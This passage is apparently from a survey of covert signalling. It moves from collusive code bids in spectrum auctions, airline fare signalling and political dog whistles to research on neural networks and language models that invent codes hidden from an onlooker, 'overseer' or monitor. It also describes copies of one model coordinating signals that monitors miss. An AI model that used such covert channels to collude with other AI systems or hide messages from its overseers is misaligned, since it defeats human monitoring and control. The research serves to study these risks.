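| D and E, adjusted for differences between markets | 3.06 | 4.41 |
| F, average price | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| F, adjusted for differences between markets | 1.23 | 1.47 |

After the adjustment, the signalling bidders paid 31 percent less for D and E licences and 16 percent less for F licences. Much of the unadjusted gap for D and E comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid $6.16 per person. Without Sprint, the average for non-signalling bidders falls from $4.34 to $3.58.

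The comparison is suggestive, but it can't show that signalling caused the discount, because companies that thought of using the last digits may also have been better at bidding in other ways. The real loss could lie anywhere between the two estimates. Cramton and Schwartz conclude that competition is a good defence, since the discount was smaller for the F licences, which attracted more competition.

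### Coincidences and codes that nobody found

Few people apart from Mercury's executive have explained what their bids meant, and Cramton and Schwartz say that the patterns they describe may be coincidental. Almost half of all possible three-digit endings are market numbers. If the endings had been random, about 23 of the 23,157 bids would have ended in 378.

Some bid endings had innocent explanations. NorthCoast, one of the six signalling bidders, ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature. Cramton and Schwartz ignored 1,551 bids that seemed to refer to market 1 (Aberdeen, South Dakota), because adding a dollar is an easy way to beat a rival's round number. In earlier auctions, the telephone company GTE had ended its bids in the digits that spell its name on a phone keypad. US West's bids are convincing as signals because it twice used the number of a licence it was fighting over,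 each time against its rival for that licence and in a market where it had shown no recent interest.

Cramton and Schwartz had to use judgment to identify retaliation from context. A computer program picked out 559 possible retaliations after round 40, which they checked by hand. They did not search for uncoded retaliation in the earlier rounds, where the program had found 1,397 candidates in 30 rounds. They also discarded some uncoded bids that had worked at once, because a rival's retreat after a single bid could easily be a coincidence. Any real signals among these would have been the most successful kind. They also left out some lone punishments that had failed, so the success rate of one half is only a rough guide.

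The search would have missed better codes. Suppose two companies had agreed beforehand on a secret number for each round, added it to the market number, and put the last three digits of the sum at the end of a bid. The endings would have looked random to everybody else, as with a one-time pad. Nobody has found such a scheme in the auction records, but nobody could have if the companies had chosen their secret numbers well. In most known cases, the sender had no prior agreement with the ally and had to be easy to understand.

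### Taking away the digits

The FCC responded by no longer letting companies choose the exact digits of their bids. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, describe the new system, click-box bidding, in which companies choose from a short menu of permitted bids. A typical menu had nine bids, each a fixed step above the last.

This stopped bidders from using codes, but they still retaliated. In a 2006 auction, T-Mobile had held the top bid for Hawaii for about 60 rounds when a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In the next round, T-Mobile took back Hawaii and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been the top bidder since round 62. T-Mobile made no other bid for Columbia in the auction. Cavalier recovered Columbia a round later and never bid for Hawaii again.

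Cavalier could understand T-Mobile's message because it knew who had outbid it. In 2008 the FCC also stopped publishing bidders' names during the auction and showed only the highest bid for each licence. Some companies objected that small bidders needed to know who else was bidding to reassure their lenders about the licences' value. Bajari and Yeo compared four auctions and found signs that the new rules had limited collusion, but they caution that the licences and the industry had also changed over those years.

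### Fares that nobody could buy

In *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994), the Department of Justice accused eight American airlines of negotiating and fixing prices through the computer system that distributed their fares. The airlines owned the system, and each sent it new fares at least once every working day. An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, when it would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when the sale would end. It could also attach footnotes, each identified by a short code.

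According to the government, an airline that wanted higher prices would file a higher fare with a first ticket date some weeks away. Rivals that agreed filed the same fare and date, while those that wanted something else filed a counterproposal. The airlines could keep postponing the date until everyone had agreed, and then the fares rose together. They put the same footnote code on several fares to show that these formed a single offer.

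Unlike the code bids, this was pure cheap talk. An airline could not lose customers over a fare that was not yet on sale, and it could withdraw the fare at any time. In an ordinary market, a company that raises its prices first risks losing business until its rivals follow. Ticket dates let an airline find out whether its rivals would follow before it took that risk.

The government's main example began in April 1989, when American Airlines offered discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago. Delta offered the same discounts on all its flights there. American wanted Delta to limit them, and it did three things:

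- It matched Delta's discounts on all its own flights, but with a last ticket date only a few days away.
- It filed the discounts again for just two flights, with a first ticket date in the future.
- It filed the same low fares, with the same footnote code and last ticket date, between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's main hubs.

A Delta employee described the Dallas–Atlanta fares as "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the fares to Atlanta before their last ticket date. For many passengers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by up to $138.

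Here the sender was American and the ally was Delta, again a rival with a shared interest in higher prices. The opponents were the passengers, the travel agents who bought on their behalf, and the officials who enforced competition law. The airlines hid more of their message than the bidders in the licence auction had. Travel agents' computers showed one route at a time and left out the footnote codes, while the airlines had software that sorted every change on every route. Delta therefore saw more of the message and had better tools for reading it. Neither advantage helped against investigators who could demand the data and the employees' notes.

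The government said it had identified more than 50 agreements affecting hundreds of routes. An economist working for the government estimated that one agreement cost passengers at least $11 million on 29 of the 400 routes it covered. No court tested these claims, because the airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Ticket dates could have an innocent purpose, such as warning travellers that a price is about to change. The government replied that the dates were wrong 54 percent of the time. Some fares stayed on sale more than two weeks after their supposed last day, and others disappeared early. Airlines could still use the dates to negotiate even though travellers could not rely on them.

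The settlement banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales that an airline had advertised to the public. It also banned footnotes that contained no information, and sets of footnotes with different codes but the same contents. These rules targeted features that were useless to customers and so could only be meant for other airlines. The airlines could still watch and match each other's current fares, and they could punish a rival by cutting prices, but only with fares that passengers could buy.

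### Dog whistles

Politicians who want to please one group of voters without alarming another can use a *dog whistle*, a phrase with an ordinary meaning for most listeners and a further meaning for one group. In his 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush spoke of the "wonder-working power" of the American people's goodness. Most listeners heard a rhetorical flourish, but many evangelical Christians would have recognised words from a hymn.

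In *Signaling without Saying* (2024), the linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready treat such phrases as signals about what kind of person the speaker is. On their account, listeners infer the hidden part from what they know about how different kinds of people talk, and groups differ in this knowledge. If the hidden part were a second dictionary meaning, every competent speaker of the language would know it and the politician could hardly deny it. The speaker chooses words by adding up how each group will feel about the kind of person it thinks is speaking, much as Farrell and Gibbons's sender adds up the payoffs from two audiences.

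Bayes' rule shows how a phrase can inform only one group of voters. Suppose 20 percent of candidates are evangelicals. A voter who knows the hymn thinks 30 percent of evangelical candidates would use the phrase but only 1 percent of others would. A voter who doesn't know the hymn thinks 5 percent of either kind would.

| Voter | Probability that the candidate is evangelical, before | After hearing the phrase |
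|---|---|---|
| Knows the hymn | 20% | 88% |
| Doesn't know the hymn | 20% | 20% |

The hymn works as a shared secret, though a poor one by a cryptographer's standards. The second voter learns nothing from the phrase only because that voter is mistaken about who uses it. A single newspaper article about the hymn could correct the mistake, and a politician can't change the hymn. This kind of mistake is impossible in the equilibria of the earlier models, where every listener knows how the sender chooses messages.

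David Kuo, who worked in Bush's White House, wrote in 2006 that staff put coded religious phrases into speeches for evangelicals to notice. Researchers writing for Religion News Service tested the strategy with fictitious candidates and concluded that it works if the religious language is not blatant. Participants in such an experiment read about one candidate in isolation, but in a real campaign opponents and journalists have an incentive to point out what a phrase means.

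Some dog whistles use no secret vocabulary. *White by Another Name* describes four experiments, with 4,307 American adults in total, on politicians' claims that Christians face discrimination. In the first two, reading about bias against Christians led white Christians, but not Black Christians, to perceive more bias against white people. In the third, white Christians thought that a politician who worried about anti-Christian bias cared more about anti-white bias, and would be more willing to fight for white people, than a comparison politician.

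In a 2024 University of Washington interview, *How claims of anti-Christian bias can serve as racial dog whistles*, the researchers said that Black participants still recognised the phrase as a dog whistle. These participants assumed that politicians were using it strategically, even though they did not themselves take "anti-Christian" to mean "anti-white". A politician who hoped to win over Black Christians by defending Christianity could therefore lose their trust.

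So Black listeners can work out most of what this phrase tells white listeners. But it also gives the politician a respectable subject. Someone who complains about bias against Christians can say they mean exactly that, and it may well be true. The researchers thought former vice president Mike Pence, for example, was probably talking sincerely about religion and sending the racial signal by accident. An experiment can measure what listeners infer from a phrase, but it can't establish that a particular politician intended it. Pointing this out is the best reply to an accusation of dog-whistling, whether or not the signal was intended.

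### Signals between people who are alike

Ordinary people face a similar problem when they want to find others who share their views without making enemies of those who don't. *The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (2018), by Paul Smaldino, Thomas Flamson and Richard McElreath, presents a mathematical model of when covert signals will spread through a population because the people who use them do better. A *covert* signal, such as an in-joke, is one that similar people tend to notice and others tend to miss, whereas an *overt* signal, such as a campaign badge, reveals a person's identity to everyone.

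A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a speaker gains 10 for each similar person who recognises the similarity, and loses some amount for each dissimilar person who recognises the difference. Everyone notices an overt signal, but only 60 percent of similar people and no dissimilar people notice a covert one. The last two columns give the speaker's average payoff per person met.

| Share of people who are similar | Loss from each hostile person | Overt signal | Covert signal |
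|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 80% | 30 | 2 | 4.8 |

Let *s* be the share of similar people, *g* the gain from a friend and *d* the loss from an enemy. If similar people notice a covert signal with probability *r* and dissimilar people with probability *e*, the covert signal is better when

(1 − *s*) × (1 − *e*) × *d* > *s* × (1 − *r*) × *g*

The left side is the hostility the speaker avoids, and the right side is the value of the friends who miss the signal. Lee and Pinker's driver makes the same comparison when choosing between a hint and an open offer. Covert signals do well when people can't avoid those who disagree with them and would suffer from their hostility. Someone who can choose their company has a high *s* in practice and does better with a badge.

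The advantage of covert signalling also depends on how people treat someone who seems to have sent no signal. In the example, a listener who misses the in-joke stays neutral. If people were hostile to anyone who had not openly declared their loyalty, covert signallers would face the hostility they were trying to avoid and would also lose potential friends who had missed the signal.

Tamara van der Does and colleagues, including Smaldino, tested the theory in *Strategic Identity Signaling in Heterogeneous Networks* (2022), using political messages from Twitter at the time of the 2020 US presidential election. To identify covert messages, they compared how well people on the author's side and the other side could detect the author's politics. They then ran an experiment in which participants adjusted their choice between covert and overt messages to the political make-up of the audience, which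 supports the theory.

This way of finding covert signals doesn't require knowing what a message's author meant, because it depends on who notices the message. It would therefore also count an accidental signal, like the one the researchers attribute to Pence. The messages in the experiment were real, but participants chose from a set the researchers had selected. The experiment therefore shows that people can match a signal to an audience, but not how often they do so in their own posts.

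## Codes in neural networks and language models

Observers usually have to guess why a bidder or politician sent a message. Researchers who study neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples or rewards, can set the sender's goal themselves. They can also show the same message to as many opponents as they like and count how often each one decodes it.

### Networks that learned to encrypt

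Abadi and Andersen (2016), in *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, trained three small networks, Alice, Bob and Eve, without telling them how to encrypt. Alice, the sender, turned a random 16-bit message and a random 16-bit key into 16 numbers. Bob, the ally, received those numbers and the key, while Eve, the opponent, received only the numbers.

Training adjusts a network to reduce a measure of its errors, called a loss. The opponent's loss was the distance between its guess and the true message. The sender and the ally had a joint loss, which added the ally's error to a penalty that depended on *e*, the number of bits the opponent got wrong:

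penalty = ((8 − *e*) ÷ 8)²

The penalty is zero when the opponent gets 8 of the 16 bits wrong, the number expected from random guessing. It is about 0.06 when the opponent gets 6 wrong and 1 when it gets none wrong. It is also 1 when the opponent gets all 16 wrong, because it could then get every bit right by reversing its answers.

The two sides trained in turn, with two rounds for the opponent for every round for the sender and ally. In one successful run, the sender and ally soon communicated well, but the opponent gradually learned to read their messages. After about 10,000 steps, their code began to change faster than the opponent could follow, and by about 15,000 steps the opponent could barely read the messages.

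A code that defeats one opponent may only exploit that opponent's weaknesses. Abadi and Andersen therefore froze the sender and the ally and trained five new opponents from scratch against them. Six of the 20 runs had already failed. In the other 14, the best new opponent got 4.67 to 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. Ten of the 20 runs met their criterion for success, which required the ally to make almost no errors and the best new opponent to get at least 6 bits wrong.

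An opponent that gets 6.1 bits wrong gets 62 percent right, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so even the successful codes leaked some information. A one-time pad with the same key would have leaked none. The networks learned a messier code, in which changing one bit of the key noticeably changed three to six of the 16 numbers. The test also covers only opponents that are similar networks, whereas cryptographers want protection from every possible attacker.

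In a second experiment, the networks could also learn what to hide. The sender saw three related numbers and published an estimate of a fourth. The estimate had to be as accurate as possible without revealing one of the three. The sender also sent an encrypted message that the ally could use to improve the estimate. The ally's estimate ended up slightly better than the public one, and the opponent could eventually guess the protected number no better than a network that had seen neither the public estimate nor the encrypted message.

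Yu, Mu and Goodman (2022), in *Emergent Covert Signaling in Adversarial Reference Games*, studied networks that send descriptions instead of bits. In a reference game, the sender describes one object so that an ally can pick it out from several. Here the networks also had to keep an opponent from picking it out. They learned to do so if they had extra training time or shared knowledge that the opponent lacked. Networks trained against an opponent used fewer messages, each with more meanings. This resembles partial pooling, since a listener who can't narrow down the meanings learns little from the message.

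These networks started without any language. Most later researchers have used language models, which have already learned the meanings of words from huge amounts of text, and have given them instructions instead of further training. These models don't need to invent a vocabulary, but the sender faces a new difficulty because the opponent knows the language as well as the ally does.

### The rules of Decrypto

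*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests language models on a board game in which a sender, the encoder, must signal to an ally, the decoder, while an opponent, the interceptor, listens. The encoder and decoder share four keywords, numbered 1 to 4, that the interceptor doesn't know.

1. The sender draws a secret code of three different digits from 1 to 4, such as 4-1-3.
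2. The sender gives three public hints, one for each digit, that refer to the meanings of the matching keywords.
3. The ally and the opponent separately guess the code.
4. Everyone sees both guesses and the true code.

The team loses if the ally guesses wrong twice or the opponent guesses right twice. It wins if it survives eight turns.

In one of Lupu and colleagues' examples, the keywords are star, jazz, thunder and plane, and the code is 4-1-3. The sender says "two", "clone" and "AC/DC".

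| Hint | Keyword | Digit | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| two | plane | 4 | A geometric plane has two dimensions |
| clone | star | 1 | Programmers can "clone" or "star" a project on the website GitHub |
| AC/DC | thunder | 3 | The band recorded the song "Thunderstruck" |

An opponent may know all three connections and still be unable to work out the code, because "two" suggests a plane only to someone who already knows that "plane" is on the list. On the first turn, the opponent can only guess at random among the 24 possible codes. The sender also relies on the ally's background knowledge. An ally who had never heard of GitHub might miss the link between "clone" and "star", though Lupu and colleagues hoped such a person would think of the clone troopers in *Star Wars*.

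The keywords are a shared secret, but the team has to use the same ones for the whole game, and like a one-time pad, they become unsafe when reused. The opponent learns the answer at the end of each turn, so after a few turns they might know that "lightning" and "Zeus" both went with the digit 3. A new hint about storms would then give that digit away, even if the opponent never worked out the keyword.

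The ally can also use the history to work out which word the sender meant. Suppose the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot". They fit 1-3-4, because nuclear fusion powers stars, but also 2-3-4, because fusion is a style of jazz. If earlier hints for the digit 2 were "trumpet" and "swing", the opponent will probably connect "fusion" with music. A careful sender who meant jazz would have avoided a hint that the opponent could decode easily, so the ally should lean towards star.

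Lupu and colleagues put this reasoning into a formula. With its weights set to 1, the ally's belief in each possible code is proportional to

(how well the hints fit the code) × (1 − the opponent's chance of guessing the code)

If the hints fit the codes 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 equally well, and the opponent would guess 1-3-4 with probability 0.2 and 2-3-4 with probability 0.6, the ally's odds are 0.8 to 0.4 in favour of 1-3-4. These are the probabilities that the opponent would miss each code. To calculate them, the ally has to consider what the sender expects the opponent to think. When an interception would do no harm, as on the last turn of a game without any interceptions so far, the sender can speak plainly and the ally can ignore the opponent's chance of guessing the code.

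### How well models and people played

The simplest players that Lupu and colleagues tested use word embeddings, which represent words as points, with similarly used words close together. The sender picks each hint at random from the *K* words nearest the keyword. The ally matches each hint to the nearest keyword, and the opponent matches it to the digit whose past hints have the nearest average position. None of these players models the others' reasoning.

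If the sender and the ally use the same map, the ally never makes a mistake, because the sender discards any hint that is closer to another keyword than to the intended one. Raising *K* makes the hints more remote, which makes them harder for the opponent without making the ally less accurate. If the sender and the ally use different maps, most games end in miscommunication once *K* is above 128. For example, the 50th nearest word to "fire" on the GloVe map is "oil", which is not among the nearest 1,000 on the Word2Vec map. The ally therefore needs to know the sender's word associations as well as the keywords.

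With *K* set to 16, two of these players using the same map did better as sender and ally than any of the four language models tested in that role. The strongest of the four were GPT-4o and a smaller model based on DeepSeek-R1. Most of the models' teams rarely survived eight turns. The models were much better at intercepting hints than at giving them, and a model did no better when paired with a copy of itself than with another model.

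Lupu and colleagues also recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B. They then replayed the human senders' hints, replacing either the ally or the opponent with a different player.

| Player | Team's wins with this player as the ally | Human team's wins with this player as the opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 40% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 17% | 20% |
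| DeepSeek-R1 | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 47% |
| GloVe | 0% | 20% |
| Word2Vec | 0% | 40% |

The human senders did better with their human allies than with any model. The embedding players decoded each other's hints perfectly but were useless as allies of people. As an opponent, though, GloVe was as hard to beat as the best language models. These percentages are rough because they come from only ten games. The replay also slightly favours the human allies, because the senders had chosen their hints for those allies after seeing how they guessed.

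### Predicting what the opponent knows

Lupu and colleagues used the same game to test *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know and believe. In one experiment, a model playing the opponent guessed the four keywords. If the guess was wrong, the researchers told the model the true keywords and asked what it had thought they were before, or what a second opponent who hadn't been told would think they were. The model passed the weak test if it named something other than the true keywords, and the strong test if it repeated its own earlier guess exactly. Most models did well on the weak test, but none passed the strong one more than 10 percent of the time.

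In a second experiment, closer to what a sender needs, Lupu and colleagues asked each model to predict the opponent's guess after the model had given its hints. Opponents guessed the code correctly about 52 percent of the time, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted a correct guess on almost every turn. The models did this even on the first turn, when the opponent had no basis for a guess, and even when the researchers stressed in the question that the opponent didn't know the keywords.

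These models answered as if the opponent could see what they could see. Their answers also didn't fit their play, since a sender that expects the opponent to guess the code should choose different hints. Llama scored lower than the others at predicting the exact guess, but that measure is misleading because a sender that always predicts that the guess will be correct will be right about 52 percent of the time without considering the opponent.

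Newer models that reason at length before answering, including Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o1, did worse than the older Llama on some of these tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a survey, still cites this result and the gap between models and people. But laboratories have long since replaced the models tested, so both findings are weak evidence of how well the best current models would play.

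A somewhat newer model had a similar problem in a different game. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play The Chameleon, in which every player except one, the opponent, knows a secret word from a public list. The other players are allies, but they don't know who the opponent is. Each player says one word in turn, and then they vote on who the opponent is. The allies win only if they identify the opponent and the opponent then fails to guess the secret word. Each ally must therefore show that they know the word without revealing it.

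With four players and 16 possible words, the allies can win about 23 percent of games without revealing anything about the secret word. They say unrelated words and always vote for the first player, who is the opponent a quarter of the time. An opponent caught this way must guess among all 16 words without a clue, so the allies win 1/4 × 15/16 of games. Teams of GPT-5 identified the opponent in 64 percent of games but won none, so the opponent, also GPT-5, must have guessed the word every time it was caught.

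Karabag and colleagues prove that extreme strategies do badly as the number of players grows. Allies who reveal almost nothing about the secret can't recognise each other, and allies who reveal a lot let the opponent work it out. A better strategy is for each ally to rule out some of the remaining words while leaving the rest equally likely. For large groups, this improves on revealing nothing by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of players.

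Telling the models to conceal more barely changed the results, but it shifted their internal activity in a consistent direction. When Karabag and colleagues pushed that activity further in the same direction, opponents guessed the word less often and the allies won more games. The researchers suggest that the models have some grasp of how to conceal a word but misjudge how much they reveal to other players.

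### Describing pictures in front of an onlooker

A sender that can invent words depends less on the opponent's ignorance. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, gave a sender and an ally the same ten images. They asked the sender to devise a code and use it to describe one of the images, so that the ally would understand but an onlooker would not. The onlooker, called the overseer, saw the same images and description, and read the description as ordinary language.

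Carmeli and colleagues compared an ally that received the sender's code with one that was told the sender was using a code and had to try to match it by devising its own from the same images. The table gives the share of 300 rounds in which each listener picked the right flag. The ally and the onlooker in each row used the same model, and random guessing would score 10 percent.

| Sender | Listener's model | Ally given the code | Ally devising its own | Onlooker |
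|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen2-VL | Qwen2-VL | 72% | 59% | 26% |
| Qwen2-VL | GPT-4o | 76% | 48% | 46% |
| Qwen2-VL | Pixtral | 60% | 18% | 17% |
| Pixtral | Pixtral | 80% | 62% | 22% |
| Pixtral | GPT-4o | 63% | 29% | 34% |
| Pixtral | Qwen2-VL | 78% | 32% | 24% |

An ally with the code had a large advantage over the onlooker in every row. Without the code, the ally that did best for each sender was a copy of that sender, and this was also true for photographs and for pictures of geometric shapes. Copies of a model tend to invent similar codes for the same images, so they can partly understand each other without having agreed on a code.

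An onlooker's general ability mattered more than whether it used the same model as the sender. GPT-4o was the best onlooker in eight of the nine combinations of sender and image set. With flags, it understood Qwen2-VL's descriptions 46 percent of the time, while an onlooker using Qwen2-VL managed 26 percent. An ally using a different model from the sender's sometimes did even worse than the onlooker, as GPT-4o did with Pixtral's descriptions. The ally's own invented code seems to have hindered it more than it helped.

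Carmeli and colleagues conclude that similar models can independently develop codes that outsiders cannot understand. That claim is too strong for the best pair, since an onlooker using GPT-4o still chose correctly about half the time. Fifteen people also tried to identify flags from GPT-4o's descriptions. They were right 31 percent of the time when the descriptions were coded, about three times the rate for guessing, and 85 percent of the time when they were ordinary.

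### Messages between copies of one model

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether two separate copies of a model could coordinate from the rules alone, without a shared code. The sender sees two words, one of which is the target, and describes each in writing. The ally, a fresh copy with no memory of what the sender was told, reads both descriptions and has to say which word is the target.

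An ally that always preferred the first word in a pair would be right half the time by luck. Shirnin and Kudelya therefore played each pair twice, with each word as the target once, and counted a success only if the ally was right both times. An ally that guessed at random would succeed 25 percent of the time, and one that always preferred the same word would never succeed. Shirnin and Kudelya tested seven models on 300 pairs.

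In the first version, the sender could write anything, including the answer itself. In the second, the sender had to hide the signal from a reader who didn't know about the game. In the last column, it also counts as a failure if a separate model, acting as a casual reader, noticed an obvious signal.

| Model | Free to say anything | Told to hide the signal | Hidden and not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
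| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

Most models succeeded much less often when they had to be subtle, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well. Some of the low scores were due more to unfinished answers than to bad signals. DeepSeek V4 Pro often kept revising its plan until it reached the length limit, which counted as a failure. Results differed little between abstract words, concrete words and words close in meaning.

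The casual reader was a small model that was not told about the game and looked only for obvious signals, so the last column doesn't show what a suspicious reader would find. The ally was told that there was a target to find. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few informal trials where the ally was not told about the game, so the ally's main advantage seems to have been being told what to look for.

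They also tested three of the models with each other, using 30 word pairs that each model had already solved with a copy of itself. Success fell from 100 percent to between 40 and 83 percent, so a listener using a different model from the speaker could still often identify the target. The drop is probably exaggerated, because using only pairs that had already been solved guaranteed the perfect score.

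Neither experiment required a sender to find out who its ally was. Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Else Is In?* that some language-model agents recognised partners through ordinary-looking public talk that monitors often missed.

### An opponent who already knows the answer

A sender may also face an opponent who knows the truth and wants the ally to get it wrong. Coded language is then pointless, because the sender has nothing to hide. *Robust Is Salient* (Huynh, 2026) studies this case in a task based on a board game about a murder. The ally must identify the correct answer among 100 possibilities, and the sender can give only one clue, chosen from a menu of three to six. The opponent sees the clue and argues for the wrong answer that the clue makes most plausible.

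Let *L* be the probability that the ally gives the right answer after hearing the clue, *M* the probability of the most plausible wrong answer, and *β* the opponent's power to persuade. In Huynh's model, the ally chooses correctly with probability

*L* ÷ (1 + *M* × (e^*β* − 1))

Suppose one clue gives the truth a probability of 0.30 and its closest rival 0.25, while a second clue gives them 0.25 and 0.10. If the opponent can't persuade anybody (*β* = 0), the first clue is better, with a success rate of 30 percent compared with 25. If *β* is 2, the success rates are about 12 and 15 percent, so the second clue is better because it leaves the opponent with a weaker alternative.

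A strong enough opponent changed the best clue in 18 percent of 200,000 possible puzzles. Huynh tested models on 108 puzzles of this kind, and in all of them the best clue against a strong opponent was the one that most plainly described the answer. In Decrypto, by contrast, the sender has to be subtle.

Because of this result, the test couldn't show whether models take the opponent into account. When Huynh told seven small models about the opponent, they changed their clue in 30 to 77 of the 108 puzzles. A model that had worked out the opponent's strategy would choose the same clue as one that picked the most obvious description, so the direction of the changes has no clear meaning. The models also changed many of their clues in puzzles where the opponent made no difference to the best clue. In 11 of 14 comparisons, Huynh couldn't distinguish the effect of mentioning the opponent from that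 of adding an irrelevant sentence.

### What it takes to learn a code

Networks that start without a language need a reward that depends on both listeners. In a task that Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017 and *Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020) reused, the reward for the sender and the ally is how well the ally decodes the message minus how well the opponent does. A perfectly clear message and a meaningless one both get a reward of zero, because the two listeners do equally well. Yu and colleagues found that training against an opponent changed the messages their networks used, which is some direct evidence that such a reward matters. Language models can manage without such a reward, as in Carmeli and colleagues' experiment, where the models had only an instruction to be understood by one listener and not the other.

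Experiments have tested more thoroughly whether the ally needs something the opponent lacks. Carmeli and colleagues tried 27 combinations of sender, listener and image set, and the ally always did better with the sender's code than without it, though sometimes by only a point or two. Abadi and Andersen also tried replacing the key shared by the sender and the ally with a secret that only the ally had. Another network turned this secret into a public key that everyone could see. Much everyday encryption also uses public keys made from secrets. In most runs, a newly trained opponent could decode the messages nearly as well as the ally. The code from one run withstood five new opponents, but its protection disappeared when the sender and the ally trained further, and Abadi and Andersen suspect that it had been obscure rather than secure.

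There is less direct evidence that a sender needs to model each listener. *Know your audience* (2022) reports that a sender trained with two listeners that perceived images differently learned to adapt to each. In Decrypto, the need for such modelling follows from Lupu and colleagues' formula for ideal play. Their language models were poor at both predicting the opponent and giving hints, but nobody has shown that the first problem caused the second. The embedding players suggest that a sender can do without a model of the opponent, at least for a while. They had no such model, yet they beat the language models because the sender and the ally made the same associations. A sender that couldn't rely on shared associations would have more need to model what each listener knows.

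Repeated feedback clearly helps networks that learn from scratch. Abadi and Andersen's sender and ally went through thousands of rounds in which the opponent broke their code and they changed it, and Yu and colleagues found that extra training time helped. The same kind of practice might improve language models, but this is only an inference. Lupu and colleagues suggest training models on Decrypto but did not try it, and the models of Carmeli and colleagues and of Shirnin and Kudelya devised their signals without practice. Feedback from a single opponent may also be misleading, since Abadi and Andersen's codes always looked safer against the opponent from training than against the best new one.

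### An opponent with the same model

An opponent that runs the same model as the ally, with the same instructions and information, should decode the message as well as the ally does. Two copies of a program give the same answer to the same input, apart from any randomness in word choice. Similarly, the opponent in Fischer and colleagues' work could copy an ally who had no private information.

None of these experiments tested exactly this case, but the design of Shirnin and Kudelya's game implies an answer. The ally knows only the rules and the two descriptions, so an opponent that used another copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro and knew the same rules should identify the target in about 96 percent of pairs, even when the sender tries to hide it. A reader who doesn't know about the game could still miss the signal.

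The same reasoning applies to the allies that devised their own codes in Carmeli and colleagues' experiment. With flags, GPT-4o scored 71 percent as an ally and 53 percent as an onlooker, although neither had seen the sender's code. If the onlooker had known there was a code and followed the ally's instructions, it should also have scored about 71 percent. An ally that had received the code would still have been ahead, at 98 percent.

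A team whose opponent uses the same model must therefore give the ally information that the opponent lacks, such as a list of code words or the four keywords in Decrypto. That information must also stay secret while the allies use it. In The Chameleon, the opponent was another copy of GPT-5 that lacked only the secret word, and the allies' remarks were enough to reveal it.
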